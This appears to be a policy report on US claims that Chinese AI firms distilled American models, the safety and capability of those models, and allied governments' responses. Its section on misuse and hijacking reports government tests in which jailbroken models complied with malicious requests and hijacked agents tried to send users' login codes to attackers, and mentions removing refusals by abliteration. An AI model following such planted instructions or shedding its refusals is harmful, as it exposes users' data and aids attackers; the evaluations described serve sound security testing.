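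Moonshot's list includes GPT-3, but OpenAI withdrew the original GPT-3 models from its API in January 2024, and the agencies trace Moonshot's campaign back only to "at least mid-2025". The entry may be a mistake for another model, or it may refer to old GPT answers in public datasets, which a developer could use without sending OpenAI a prompt.

The claim about Fable 5 and Kimi K3 narrowly passes the test. Anthropic published the system card for Fable 5, the technical document that accompanies a release, on 9 June 2026. Moonshot had released K3 by 22 July, when Kratsios accused the company. Moonshot therefore had at most about six weeks to collect answers, filter them and train on them. That is enough time for a round of post-training, but not to pretrain a model of K3's size. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers to improve a nearly finished K3, but not as the foundation for it.

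### What "likely" and "awareness" mean

The agencies state their charges against the companies as facts, but they qualify what they say about Beijing. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (2015) defines such qualifiers for American intelligence agencies. "Almost certain" means a probability above 95 per cent, and "very likely" means 80 to 95 per cent. "Likely" and "probable" mean 55 to 80 per cent, so analysts who write "likely" accept a 20 to 45 per cent chance of being wrong.

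The directive treats confidence separately from likelihood and bases it on the quality of the sources and reasoning. An analyst may think something likely but have low confidence in that judgement because it comes from one poor source. The agencies gave no confidence level for their statement about Beijing and did not define "likely". CISA is also not an intelligence agency, so the scale is only a guide to what they probably meant.

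The agencies also worded their claim about the Chinese government in two ways. In the summary, they wrote that the six firms extracted data "likely with Chinese government awareness". In the section on attribution, they wrote that the Chinese AI sector turned to a distillation strategy "likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government". The second claim is easy to accept, given the industrial policies that The Straits Times described and the American complaints to Beijing in April and July. Saying that officials knew at the time that particular firms were using false accounts is much more serious. The agencies do not say which officials knew, or when.

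Being aware of an activity also falls some way short of directing it. Jason Healey's *Beyond Attribution* (2012) proposed a ten-category spectrum of state responsibility for cyber attacks. In the milder categories, a government prohibits attacks, fails to stop them, ignores them or encourages them. In the more serious ones, it shapes, coordinates, orders or carries them out. Beijing's published policies encourage the technique, but the agencies' wording would place its conduct towards the false accounts at about "ignored". CyberScoop reported that China's leaders tacitly encourage the practice but do not direct it, a stronger claim than "awareness" or "knowledge".

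The difference has legal consequences. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a private company's conduct counts as the state's when the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. It is not enough that the state knew about the conduct. A state may still have a duty not to knowingly let its territory be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states, which the International Court of Justice recognised in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949. That duty would be difficult to apply to a breach of Anthropic's terms of service. According to a US official, Chinese officials at the Chengdu meetings in July said they were open to acting where conduct amounted to intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. They could therefore still say that they knew of distillation but not of any offence.

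Florian Egloff and Max Smeets, in *Publicly Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2021), distinguish publicly naming a culprit from identifying one. They argue that governments should weigh the political situation, allies' positions and the legal context as well as the intelligence, and that more public attribution is not always better. Publishing evidence can also reveal how an agency obtained it, which would be a particular problem if the agencies had learned about a training run from inside a Chinese company. The public evidence is thin, but the secret case could therefore be either strong or weak. The decision to publish mainly shows that the US government thought the accusation was worth making two weeks before Xi Jinping's planned visit to Washington.

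### How much distillation explains

Even if every earlier finding were secure, they would not show that the answers made the Chinese models better. In Rawat and colleagues' experiments, 5 of the 24 distilled student models did not improve on their base models in both mathematics tests. Gains also depended on the teacher model. Alibaba's small Qwen-2.5-3B scored 39.8 on one of the tests before distillation. After training on about 1,000 answers to one set of prompts, it scored 42.6 with Meta's Llama as the teacher, 45.6 with a larger Qwen model and 53.4 with gpt-oss-120b.

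All three of those teachers are open-weight. A Chinese firm without access to Claude could still distil such models, so unauthorised distillation adds only the difference between what the firm gains from a closed teacher and what it would gain from the best one it could use freely. Outsiders cannot measure that difference for Kimi K3. Moonshot could measure it by retraining K3 without the American models' answers, but it has little reason to publish the result.

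The US official who told Reuters that distillation was the main reason for the narrowing gap made a stronger claim than the Anthropic executive who said in July that it had helped to cut China's lag. A Moonshot executive told Chinese media in July that the "breakthrough performance" of the company's K3 model came from fundamental innovations and not from distillation or copying, according to Hindustan Times. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that the company credited changes to the model's architecture. Moonshot was denying that distillation explained the improvement, which is different from denying that its staff had collected Claude's answers.

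Dean Ball thinks distillation may have mattered earlier but does not mainly explain recent advances. His view is notable because his employer, OpenAI, is one of the accusers. It also fits how distillation works, since a developer gains most from a teacher model far ahead of its own and less as the gap narrows. But it would be hard to reconcile with the agencies' account, in which the campaigns were still growing more sophisticated in 2026, unless the firms were working harder for smaller returns.

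Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that efforts to stop distillation would affect some Chinese laboratories sooner than limits on remote computing power, because they disrupt the post-training behind intermediate releases. Limits on remote computing power would do more harm to the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. Other participants in the debate often do not distinguish between these two stages. If Chan is right, distillation could matter a great deal to the updates a firm issues every few months and much less to the underlying model, so the US official and the Chinese insiders who contradicted him could both be partly right.

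Events in 2027 may not settle the argument, because Chinese laboratories now face two obstacles at once. American providers are trying to cut off distillation, and the Commerce Department is restricting overseas computing. Zhipu, which the agencies call Z.AI, is already late with its GLM-5.5 model. One person familiar with the matter said the computing restrictions could push the release into 2027, but Anthropic also said in September that it had disrupted distillation by the firm. If the gap with American models widens, as Chan expects, US officials could credit the campaign against distillation, while Moonshot could blame the lack of chips.

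## The claim that distilled models are dangerous to those who use them

Because a third country loses nothing directly when a Chinese firm copies an American company's model, the State Department also used its April cable to warn foreign officials about the risks of using the copies. In the passages that The Straits Times carried, the department claimed that the copies match the originals only on selected benchmark tests, and that the distillation campaigns "deliberately strip security protocols" and undo the mechanisms that keep models neutral.

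The day before, Kratsios had written in his White House memorandum only that the campaigns "allow" foreign actors to strip the protocols and undo the mechanisms, as quoted in Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The State Department dropped "allow" and so claimed that copiers had done this, not just that they could. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an association of leading AI developers, makes a still weaker claim than the White House, that malicious actors can copy a model's abilities "without necessarily replicating" its safety measures.

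Most measurements relevant to these claims come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the US Commerce Department. CAISI is not neutral, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used its first evaluation to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But it has also published results that favour Chinese developers, and it tested one model jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

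### Performance on familiar and unfamiliar tests

CAISI's first evaluation, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1 on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in software engineering and hacking. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reported that V3.1 solved 40 per cent of the hacking exercises in a set called Cybench, compared with 74 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.

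A week after the cable, CAISI (2026) published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that tested the State Department's claim about selected benchmarks more directly. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4 was about as capable as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were about two months old, but on CAISI's benchmarks it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick those on which DeepSeek did badly.

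| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School olympiad mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in public software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (not public) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
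| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Difficult hacking exercises | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimate) |

V4 kept up on mathematics and science questions but fell well behind on the two tests whose tasks developers could not easily have seen. To combine the results, CAISI used a method from school testing. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI found the abilities and difficulties that best fit the scores, then converted the abilities to a scale on which 400 points mean ten times the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800. On a task that V4 has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

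The State Department was therefore right that V4 looks better on selected benchmarks, but distillation is only one possible reason. Any developer may report the tests on which its model does best, and public benchmark questions end up in training data without anyone copying a model.

The original model is also the wrong comparison for many users, because a company that needs to run a model on its own servers cannot choose GPT-5.5 or Claude. It can choose gpt-oss, but Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking beat gpt-oss on seven of the eight benchmarks in a table CAISI published in December 2025. In November 2026, a joint investigation by two House committees found that the United States lacked an open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market wanted (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

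CAISI found in 2025 that one American model was 35 per cent cheaper on average than DeepSeek's best model at a similar level of performance. By May 2026, DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the most comparable American model, on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 per cent less to 41 per cent more. That is a real advantage for users, but a smaller one than the State Department's phrase "a fraction of the cost" suggests. The department may have meant the cost of development.

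Last summer, the copies seemed to fall short most clearly in hacking. In July, the British and American governments' institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, gave Kimi K3 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside Google's Chrome browser and asked it to build working attacks. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 never gained full control of the target, while the leading American models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the American models reached step 28.5, though K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

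The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation explains this pattern. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a developer that trained on Claude's answers would have few examples of that skill. This is plausible for K3, but it doesn't fit GLM-5.2, which Z.AI, another of the accused firms, released in June 2026. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched an American model from December in overall ability and one from February in hacking. If a lack of hacking answers from Claude had held it back, it should have lagged further in hacking than in overall ability.

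The gap may also have closed since. According to the House committees, an American developer reported in September that Z.AI's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks at about the level of Mythos Preview, a Claude model that Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. The committees concluded that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cyber security. American officials can argue that the copies are too weak to rely on or strong enough to be dangerous, but they need to say which skill they mean.

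### Resistance to misuse and hijacking

"Security protocols" could mean a model's refusal of harmful requests, which mainly protects other people from the user, or its resistance to hijacking, which protects the user. In a hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent reads while working for someone else.

DeepSeek's 2025 models did badly in tests of both jailbreaking and agent hijacking. CAISI's testers used a common jailbreak to make overtly malicious requests. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94 per cent of them, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow an attacker's instructions. In one hijacking test that Ticong describes, agents using the original R1 tried to send out the user's two-factor login codes 37 per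 cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the American models. The hijacking tests took place in a simulated environment.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did much better. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded. An automated search for new attacks took longer to break GLM-5.2 than the other open-weight models, though American closed models took longer still. GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten tasks that required it to develop an attack step by step, and it answered sensitive questions about biology more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese ones.

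The security agencies accuse Z.AI of distilling American models, so its GLM-5.2 is evidence against the claim that such campaigns produce models without safeguards. Kimi K3 is better evidence for the claim, because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations in the July tests. But those tests cannot show that K3's safeguards were worse than its rivals', because the institutes had switched off the American models' outer filters to measure their capabilities.

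Foreign buyers can learn little about safety from the Chinese developers' own documents. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, looked for published safety results for 857 models that nine large Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found results for 31 of them, or 3.6 per cent, and only nine of those had results published by the time of release, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). SemiAnalysis cautioned that companies may have run tests without publishing the results.

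### Whether distillation causes the weaknesses

A company that distils Claude trains its own model on Claude's answers. It gets neither Claude's weights, which contain some of its safeguards, nor the separate filters on Anthropic's servers, which provide others. The distilled model will learn from Claude to refuse harmful requests only if the company asks Claude harmful questions and keeps the refusals as training examples. A developer that wants coding skill has no reason to ask such questions, and would probably discard a refusal as a failed answer. In most cases, then, it would be more accurate to say that the safeguards were "left out" than "stripped".

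Training on harmless answers can also weaken safeguards that the student already has. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning a model on benign examples made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, though less so than fine-tuning on deliberately harmful ones. This may explain the small drop in safety in the Shanghai experiment. The student kept nearly all the safety training that Alibaba had given it, so in that case the base model mattered far more than the teacher.

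In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues tested whether a teacher model can pass a trait to a student through unrelated data. They gave the teacher a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write only sequences of numbers. Students trained on the numbers acquired the trait, but only when teacher and student came from the same or a very similar base model. Chinese developers do not have Claude's base model, so they should not expect their models to inherit Anthropic's safety training through Claude's answers on other subjects.

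No evaluator has published the comparison that would settle the matter for any of the six firms. It would involve training the same base model with and without the American answers and giving both versions the safety tests. The differences between the accused firms, and the changes some have made recently, suggest that each developer's own effort matters a lot. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have reduced the offensive hacking ability of their latest models after Beijing proposed an export ban on such technology. Huawei and Zhejiang University also retrained R1, and Huawei says the new version blocks nearly all common threats. If that is true, the weakness CAISI measured in R1 could be repaired without changing where the model's abilities came from.

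Open weights are a separate reason a model may lack safeguards. Anyone who downloads a model can train the refusals out of it or use a technique called abliteration, which suppresses the internal activity associated with refusing. The House committees estimate that removing safeguards takes a few thousand dollars of computing. CAISI therefore regards its safeguard tests on open models as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse them. The same applies to any open-weight model, distilled or not, including gpt-oss, which OpenAI released with its own safety training.

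But open weights do not explain the 94 per cent figure, since CAISI obtained it by prompting alone. One of the four American models in that evaluation, gpt-oss, also has open weights. If the 8 per cent is a simple average over all four, gpt-oss complied with at most 32 per cent of the requests. An open-weight developer can evidently make a model much harder to jailbreak than DeepSeek did in 2025.

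The worst consequences of removable safeguards fall on people who did not choose to use the model. In October CrowdStrike, an American security company, said hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. The House committees also cite breaches at several South Korean banks, in which an attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Following American advice to avoid DeepSeek would not have protected a bank from those attacks.

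### Political neutrality

In its two 2025 evaluations, CAISI measured political bias by asking about subjects on which the Chinese Communist Party has an official line and counting how often the answers followed it. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives as the American models. Ticong puts the rate for DeepSeek V3.1 at 5 per cent in English and 12 per cent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American models. Kimi K2 Thinking followed the party's line on about 26 per cent of points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had enlarged its set of questions before it tested Kimi, so the Kimi and DeepSeek percentages are not comparable.

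CAISI's evaluations of V4, GLM-5.2 and K3 contain no such results. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained to Lutnick in August that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing them, although the administration had directed it to do this research in its AI Action Plan. The State Department has been warning other countries about political bias since April, while CAISI has published no new measurements of it.

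In the most detailed recent test, *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) of the model evaluation company Vals AI put hundreds of politically sensitive questions to Chinese, American and other models and let them answer freely. He scored the answers from −1 to +1, where positive scores meant agreeing with Beijing's positions or presenting the government favourably from a Western liberal-democratic perspective. Chinese models gave more favourable answers in Chinese than in English, and generally less favourable ones when told that a company in the United States was using them. Most recent Chinese models rarely refused to answer, but often endorsed official positions. Some were openly critical. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash replied that the violations are "extensively documented".

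These results give a ministry that works in Spanish or Arabic less reason for concern than one that works in Chinese. Bias that appears when nobody has asked a political question is a harder problem. Ozerov found that some models, including OpenAI's latest image model, insert official Chinese wording that implies Taiwan is part of China while doing routine tasks. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) describes more obvious censorship in Alibaba's Qwen, which does not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong.

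The State Department's third claim is therefore partly right about the models but probably wrong about the reason. Chinese law requires developers to control political content whether or not they train on Claude's answers. Distillation should, if anything, pull a student model towards its teacher's views, though the two need not share the same politics. Thinking Machines' Inkling, which learned partly from Kimi K2.5, appears among the models least favourable to China in what seems to be Ozerov's ranking. The best evidence linking distillation to censorship is Anthropic's allegation that DeepSeek asked Claude to reword questions about dissidents, but Anthropic could only infer DeepSeek's purpose.

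Foreign officials may also disagree with Washington about what counts as neutral. The phrase "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking" echoes President Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI" in the federal government. Diplomats can cite CAISI's figures on party narratives, but those figures do not establish that American models are neutral on other subjects.

### Bans on DeepSeek and the location of the model

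Most official bans on DeepSeek stem from a concern about data privacy. Someone who types a question into DeepSeek's app or website sends it to a Chinese company, which may have to share it with the authorities. *DeepSeek Unmasked*, an April 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, treats the app's transfer of data to China separately from the model's censorship. In the passages CyberScoop quoted, the committee's warning about intelligence gathering concerned "the DeepSeek website and app".

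A ministry that downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs them on its own servers keeps its questions and documents there, unless the surrounding software sends them elsewhere. CAISI tested the models this way, so its results describe risks that remain even when no data reaches DeepSeek.

| Risk | DeepSeek's app or website | Weights on the user's own servers | Role of distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
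| Questions and files reach a Chinese company | Yes | No | None |
| An attacker hijacks an agent | Yes | Yes | Unproven |
| Answers follow Beijing's line | Yes | Yes, though further training can reduce it | Probably minor |
| Someone removes the model's refusals | Only through jailbreaks | Yes, cheaply | None |

The two kinds of risk overlap when a model works as an agent with access to private files. A hijacked agent can send those files out even if it runs on a ministry's own servers, but the files would go to whoever planted the instructions, who may not be in China. The user can limit the damage by restricting which files the agent may read and which outside addresses it can reach.

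A government's ban on DeepSeek's app is weak evidence that it accepts the State Department's warning about distilled models, because an entirely original Chinese model would raise the same privacy concern if its users' data went to China. A company in Frankfurt or Singapore can also host DeepSeek's weights for its customers, whose privacy then depends on that company and the law of the country where it operates.

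## How allied and partner governments respond to such warnings

A foreign government is unlikely to act on an American warning about Chinese models unless it believes the accusation, sees a risk to its own interests and can afford an alternative. The published evidence is thinnest on whether the six firms trained particular models on answers from American ones. The harm that US officials describe falls mainly on American companies. When the agencies issued the September advisory, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said that distillation campaigns "threaten to close the gap in advancements made by American companies", according to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*. A country without a leading AI company may welcome a smaller gap because it brings lower prices and more suppliers. As for alternatives, two House committees found in November that the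 United States had no open-weight model at the price and performance the market wanted.

A government may also comply with a warning it does not believe, because it wants something else from Washington. The Korea Times' *As US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026) cites Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, who say that Britain and Germany have no powerful frontier models of their own and may need to align with the United States to get data centres and chips.

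### Huawei and 5G

The closest precedent is the American campaign against Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications company whose equipment many countries planned to use in their 5G mobile networks. From 2018, US officials told allies that Chinese law could require Huawei to help Beijing spy on or disrupt those networks. Australia excluded suppliers subject to such requirements in August 2018, after its own security review.

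Britain examined Huawei's equipment itself and reached a different conclusion from the United States. Since 2010 a centre in Oxfordshire had done this work, overseen by a board led by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The board's 2019 report described serious defects in Huawei's software, but the NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them. On 28 January 2020 the government allowed Huawei to supply up to 35 per cent of the outer part of a network, which connects phones to masts, although the United States had warned that it might share less intelligence with allies that used the company's equipment. The government barred Huawei from the core, which routes the traffic, and from areas near sensitive sites such as nuclear plants.

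In May 2020 the US Commerce Department extended its controls to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American software or equipment. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that Huawei would have to rebuild its supply chain with components whose security Britain could no longer vouch for. On 14 July the British government told mobile operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of the year and to remove it from their networks by the end of 2027. Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, told the House of Commons that the restrictions would delay 5G by two to three years in all and cost up to £2 billion.

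The British government reversed its decision on Huawei within six months, without announcing any new evidence of spying. It cited the US chip rule, but other pressures had grown too. In March, 38 Conservative MPs had voted against their own government over Huawei, and at the end of June Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong. The chip rule may have decided the matter, or it may have given ministers a technical reason for a change they already wanted.

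Germany moved more slowly. In March 2019 the US ambassador, Richard Grenell, warned its economy minister in a letter that using Huawei could reduce intelligence cooperation. The German parliament passed a law in 2021 letting the interior ministry ban risky components, but the government did not reach an agreement with the three main operators until July 2024. They promised to remove Chinese components from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026 and to replace the Chinese software that manages the rest by the end of 2029, but they could keep Chinese antennas. Strand Consult, a Danish research firm, had estimated that Huawei supplied 59 per cent of Germany's 5G radio equipment, so a quick removal would have been expensive.

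Hungary, also a NATO ally, declined. Its foreign minister, Péter Szijjártó, said in November 2019 that Huawei would take part in building the country's 5G network. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) also kept its Huawei equipment, although the United States had tied the issue to the sale of F-35 fighter aircraft. In December 2021 the UAE suspended talks on the purchase. It has since joined the American grouping on AI supply chains, so refusing the request did not end its technical cooperation with Washington.

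These cases suggest that American arguments alone did little where operators already relied on Huawei, and that changes in what Huawei could supply did more. But a phone network needs spare parts and software updates from its supplier for years, whereas a ministry that has downloaded a model's weights can run them indefinitely, even if the developer loses access to chips. The Commerce Department's November rule on remote computing may slow the development of future Chinese models without affecting the ones people already use.

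Mobile networks are also easier to regulate than AI models. A government licenses a handful of operators and can order them to remove equipment, whereas any programmer can download a model. García-Herrero (2026) argues in *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI*, a commentary for the Chinese news organisation Caixin, that policy can isolate hardware supply chains but that software crosses borders too easily for a complete separation.

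Allies had non-American alternatives to Huawei, chiefly Ericsson of Sweden, Nokia of Finland and Samsung of South Korea. The strongest alternatives to Chinese AI models are mostly American. France's Mistral is an exception, and its October model outperforms some advanced Chinese ones, The Korea Times reports. The US campaign against Huawei took about two years to produce a ban in Britain and six to produce an agreement in Germany. Seven months have passed since the April cable, which is too little time to treat allies' lack of action as a refusal.

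### Responses since April 2026

By early December 2026, no government in a position to support the American accusation seems to have done so publicly. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, Britain, the European Union, India, the Gulf states and the countries of South-East Asia do not appear to have publicly endorsed or disputed the April cable or the September advisory.

A government's public silence about these warnings is weak evidence of what it thinks. Governments usually reply to American diplomats in confidence, and neither the known passages of the April cable nor the September advisory contains a request for action that they would need to announce.

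Allies also had a diplomatic reason to keep quiet. On 26 September, less than three weeks after the advisory, news broke of a US-China dialogue on AI. *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*, in The Business Times, describes the dialogue as a pragmatic effort to put guardrails on the technology race. An ally that had just publicly accused six Chinese companies would have risked angering Beijing while Washington was negotiating.

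### The DeepSeek restrictions of 2025

Several governments had acted against DeepSeek long before the State Department sent its cable, so those measures were not a response to it.

| Government | Date in 2025 | Measure | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 30 January | Data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data | How the company collected and used personal data |
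| Taiwan | 31 January | Digital ministry told public bodies not to use DeepSeek | Data leaks and cross-border transfers |
| Australia | 4 February | Home Affairs department ordered agencies to remove DeepSeek products from government devices | Data collection, and a foreign government's power over the company |
| South Korea | 15 February | Regulator had new downloads of the app suspended until late April | Handling and transfer of personal data |
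| Germany | 27 June | Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as unlawful | Transfers of data to China |
| Czech Republic | 9 July | Government barred public administration from using DeepSeek's services | The Chinese state's access to data |

OpenAI's accusation that DeepSeek had distilled its models became public the day before Italy's order, but none of these authorities gave distillation as its reason. South Korea let downloads resume once DeepSeek had changed its practices, which suggests it had not objected to how the company trained its model. The Czech cyber security agency said its warning did not cover DeepSeek's open models when an organisation ran them locally, without contact with the company's servers. India's finance ministry told its staff in January 2025 to keep both DeepSeek and ChatGPT off office devices, so its concern extended to an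 American product.

Italy acted only ten days after DeepSeek released R1. Its regulator could question the company directly instead of relying on American intelligence, the data belonged to Italian citizens, and users of the free chatbot could easily switch to another. Governments responding to the distillation warnings have none of these advantages.

### Chinese models abroad

Chinese open-weight models had spread widely before the warnings began. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, reported in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) that Chinese models made up about 17 per cent of the site's downloads in the year to August 2025, compared with just under 16 per cent for American models. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, reported in December 2025 that the share of Chinese open-weight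 models in its weekly traffic had risen from 1.2 per cent in late 2024 to nearly 30 per cent in some weeks, with an average of about 13 per cent for the year. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions.

None of these figures measures total worldwide use of Chinese models, because automated systems can download the same model thousands of times and a single download may serve millions of people. All three counts also predate the April cable, so they show the size of the task American diplomats faced when they began their warnings, but not whether anyone has changed supplier since.

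Decisions by governments and the companies close to them are better evidence of how they respond. In November 2025 AI Singapore, a national research programme, released a version of its language model for South-East Asia built on Alibaba's Qwen, having previously used American models. In September 2026, the month of the advisory, the Saudi company Humain unveiled a platform based on a Chinese company's open model. Saudi Arabia also has a deal with Nvidia for advanced American chips, so it has not had to choose between American and Chinese technology.

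Even close allies distinguish between uses of Chinese models. Takahiro Tsuchiya, a professor at Kyoto University of Foreign Studies, told The Korea Times that Japan would not reject cheaper Chinese models for "lower-risk applications". A company that uses a Chinese model to sort invoices has much less to fear from political bias or hijacking than a ministry whose AI agent reads confidential email, so a total ban would do Japan more harm than good. American diplomats might have more success asking for restrictions on particular uses.

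Poorer countries also need an alternative to Chinese models that they can afford. China has provided official grants and loans for projects involving AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, according to AidData, a research laboratory at William & Mary in Virginia. Nigeria, Zambia and Ghana are among the largest recipients. Some of this money has probably paid for equipment and services rather than models, but it gives these governments a reason to avoid quarrelling with Beijing over how DeepSeek or Moonshot trained its models.

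### Rubio's cable on the "kill switch"

In July the State Department had to answer allies' doubts about American technology. On 12 June the administration had blocked foreign nationals from using Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most advanced models, on national security grounds, and Anthropic suspended access to them worldwide. The administration lifted the ban later that month, but European lawmakers renewed their calls for independence from American technology, and Asian technology executives promoted their own products, according to *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

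Christophe Grudler, a member of the European Parliament, said the United States had shown that it held "a real 'kill-switch' over essential technologies" and was willing to use it. Aura Salla, from the parliament's largest political group, said Europe could not keep building on access that a foreign government could cut off overnight.

On 16 July, Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent diplomats a cable with talking points against this argument. It said that pausing narrow uses of a model, or testing a powerful one for 30 days before release, was not a kill switch. The 30-day testing period referred to President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which asked companies to voluntarily submit new models for cyber security tests. The cable did not mention Anthropic or the June ban.

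Grudler and Salla had objected to the US government's power to make a company cut off its foreign customers, and the administration had just used that power. A company in Warsaw that had built its software on Fable in early June lost access. Rubio was right that no official has a button that turns off American models, but the government didn't need one to cut off foreign customers.

The same episode makes open weights more attractive, because customers keep the models they have downloaded. It is also relevant to the accusation that Moonshot distilled Fable, because the June interruption shortened the already brief period in which the company could have collected the model's answers.

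Rubio also told diplomats to oppose "digital sovereignty" measures, by which he meant efforts to limit American companies' access to foreign markets, make them store data locally, charge them for network use or subject them to local content rules. He told diplomats to present American AI as the best available and to describe building a rival system from scratch as a waste of time and resources. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, had called such attempts "backward and counterproductive" in an editorial.

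In line with the April cable, American diplomats had warned foreign governments against relying on Chinese models. They were now also discouraging those governments from building their own, which largely left them to buy American. The instruction is also hard to reconcile with the one action allies had already taken, which was to enforce their privacy laws. Italy, South Korea and Berlin's data protection commissioner restricted DeepSeek under laws that limit what foreign companies may do with local users' data. Earlier in 2026 Rubio had told diplomats to oppose data sovereignty measures that affect American firms. A government that weakens such rules to please Washington will find it harder to use them against a Chinese app.

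China made the opposite argument. On 16 July, the date of Rubio's cable, 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. A week later, Beijing made respect for "digital sovereignty" the central principle of a paper it published for a United Nations meeting, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026).

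China may not be a reliable supplier of AI models either. In August, Outlook Business reported that China was considering restrictions on foreign access to some of its advanced models. If it adopts them, countries that have built on Chinese models can keep the weights they have but may not get better ones. American diplomats could make that argument without proving that Chinese firms distilled American models.

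### Pax Silica and the letter to 35 governments

The State Department also launched Pax Silica, a group of governments, in December 2025 to secure supplies of the minerals, energy, semiconductors and other inputs that AI needs. Members sign the non-binding *Pax Silica Declaration*, which describes trustworthy AI systems as essential to "mutual security and prosperity". By June 2026 they included Japan, South Korea, India, Britain, Germany, the UAE and the European Union, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

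At a summit on 25 June, 13 days after the Anthropic ban, 35 governments signed a looser AI Opportunity Statement. Outlook India reported that, according to Japan's foreign ministry, the statement covered cooperation on AI research, computing infrastructure, energy and critical minerals. Some of the signatories had not joined Pax Silica.

In August Reuters saw an undated draft of a State Department letter to all 35 governments. The draft said that Pax Silica was a commitment, not a "membership subscription", and that no government could combine it with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It urged governments to "choose deliberately". The draft did not name China, but a US official told Reuters it was meant to make clear that "you can't have it both ways". Outlook Business reported that the department would not comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal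 documents".

There is no public sign that the department had sent the letter by early December. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) reported that the department had not publicly adopted the draft's position as of 21 August. By late October it had moved towards that position, telling The Korea Times that it could not trust a Pax Silica member that was also "substantively engaging" in rival AI initiatives.

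That wording is softer than the draft letter's. The letter objected to membership of another initiative, whereas the public statement objects to substantive engagement, which a government could deny even if it belonged to the Chinese organisation. The change may reflect legal caution or reluctance to expel a member. The State Department made its position public without setting a deadline or naming a penalty.

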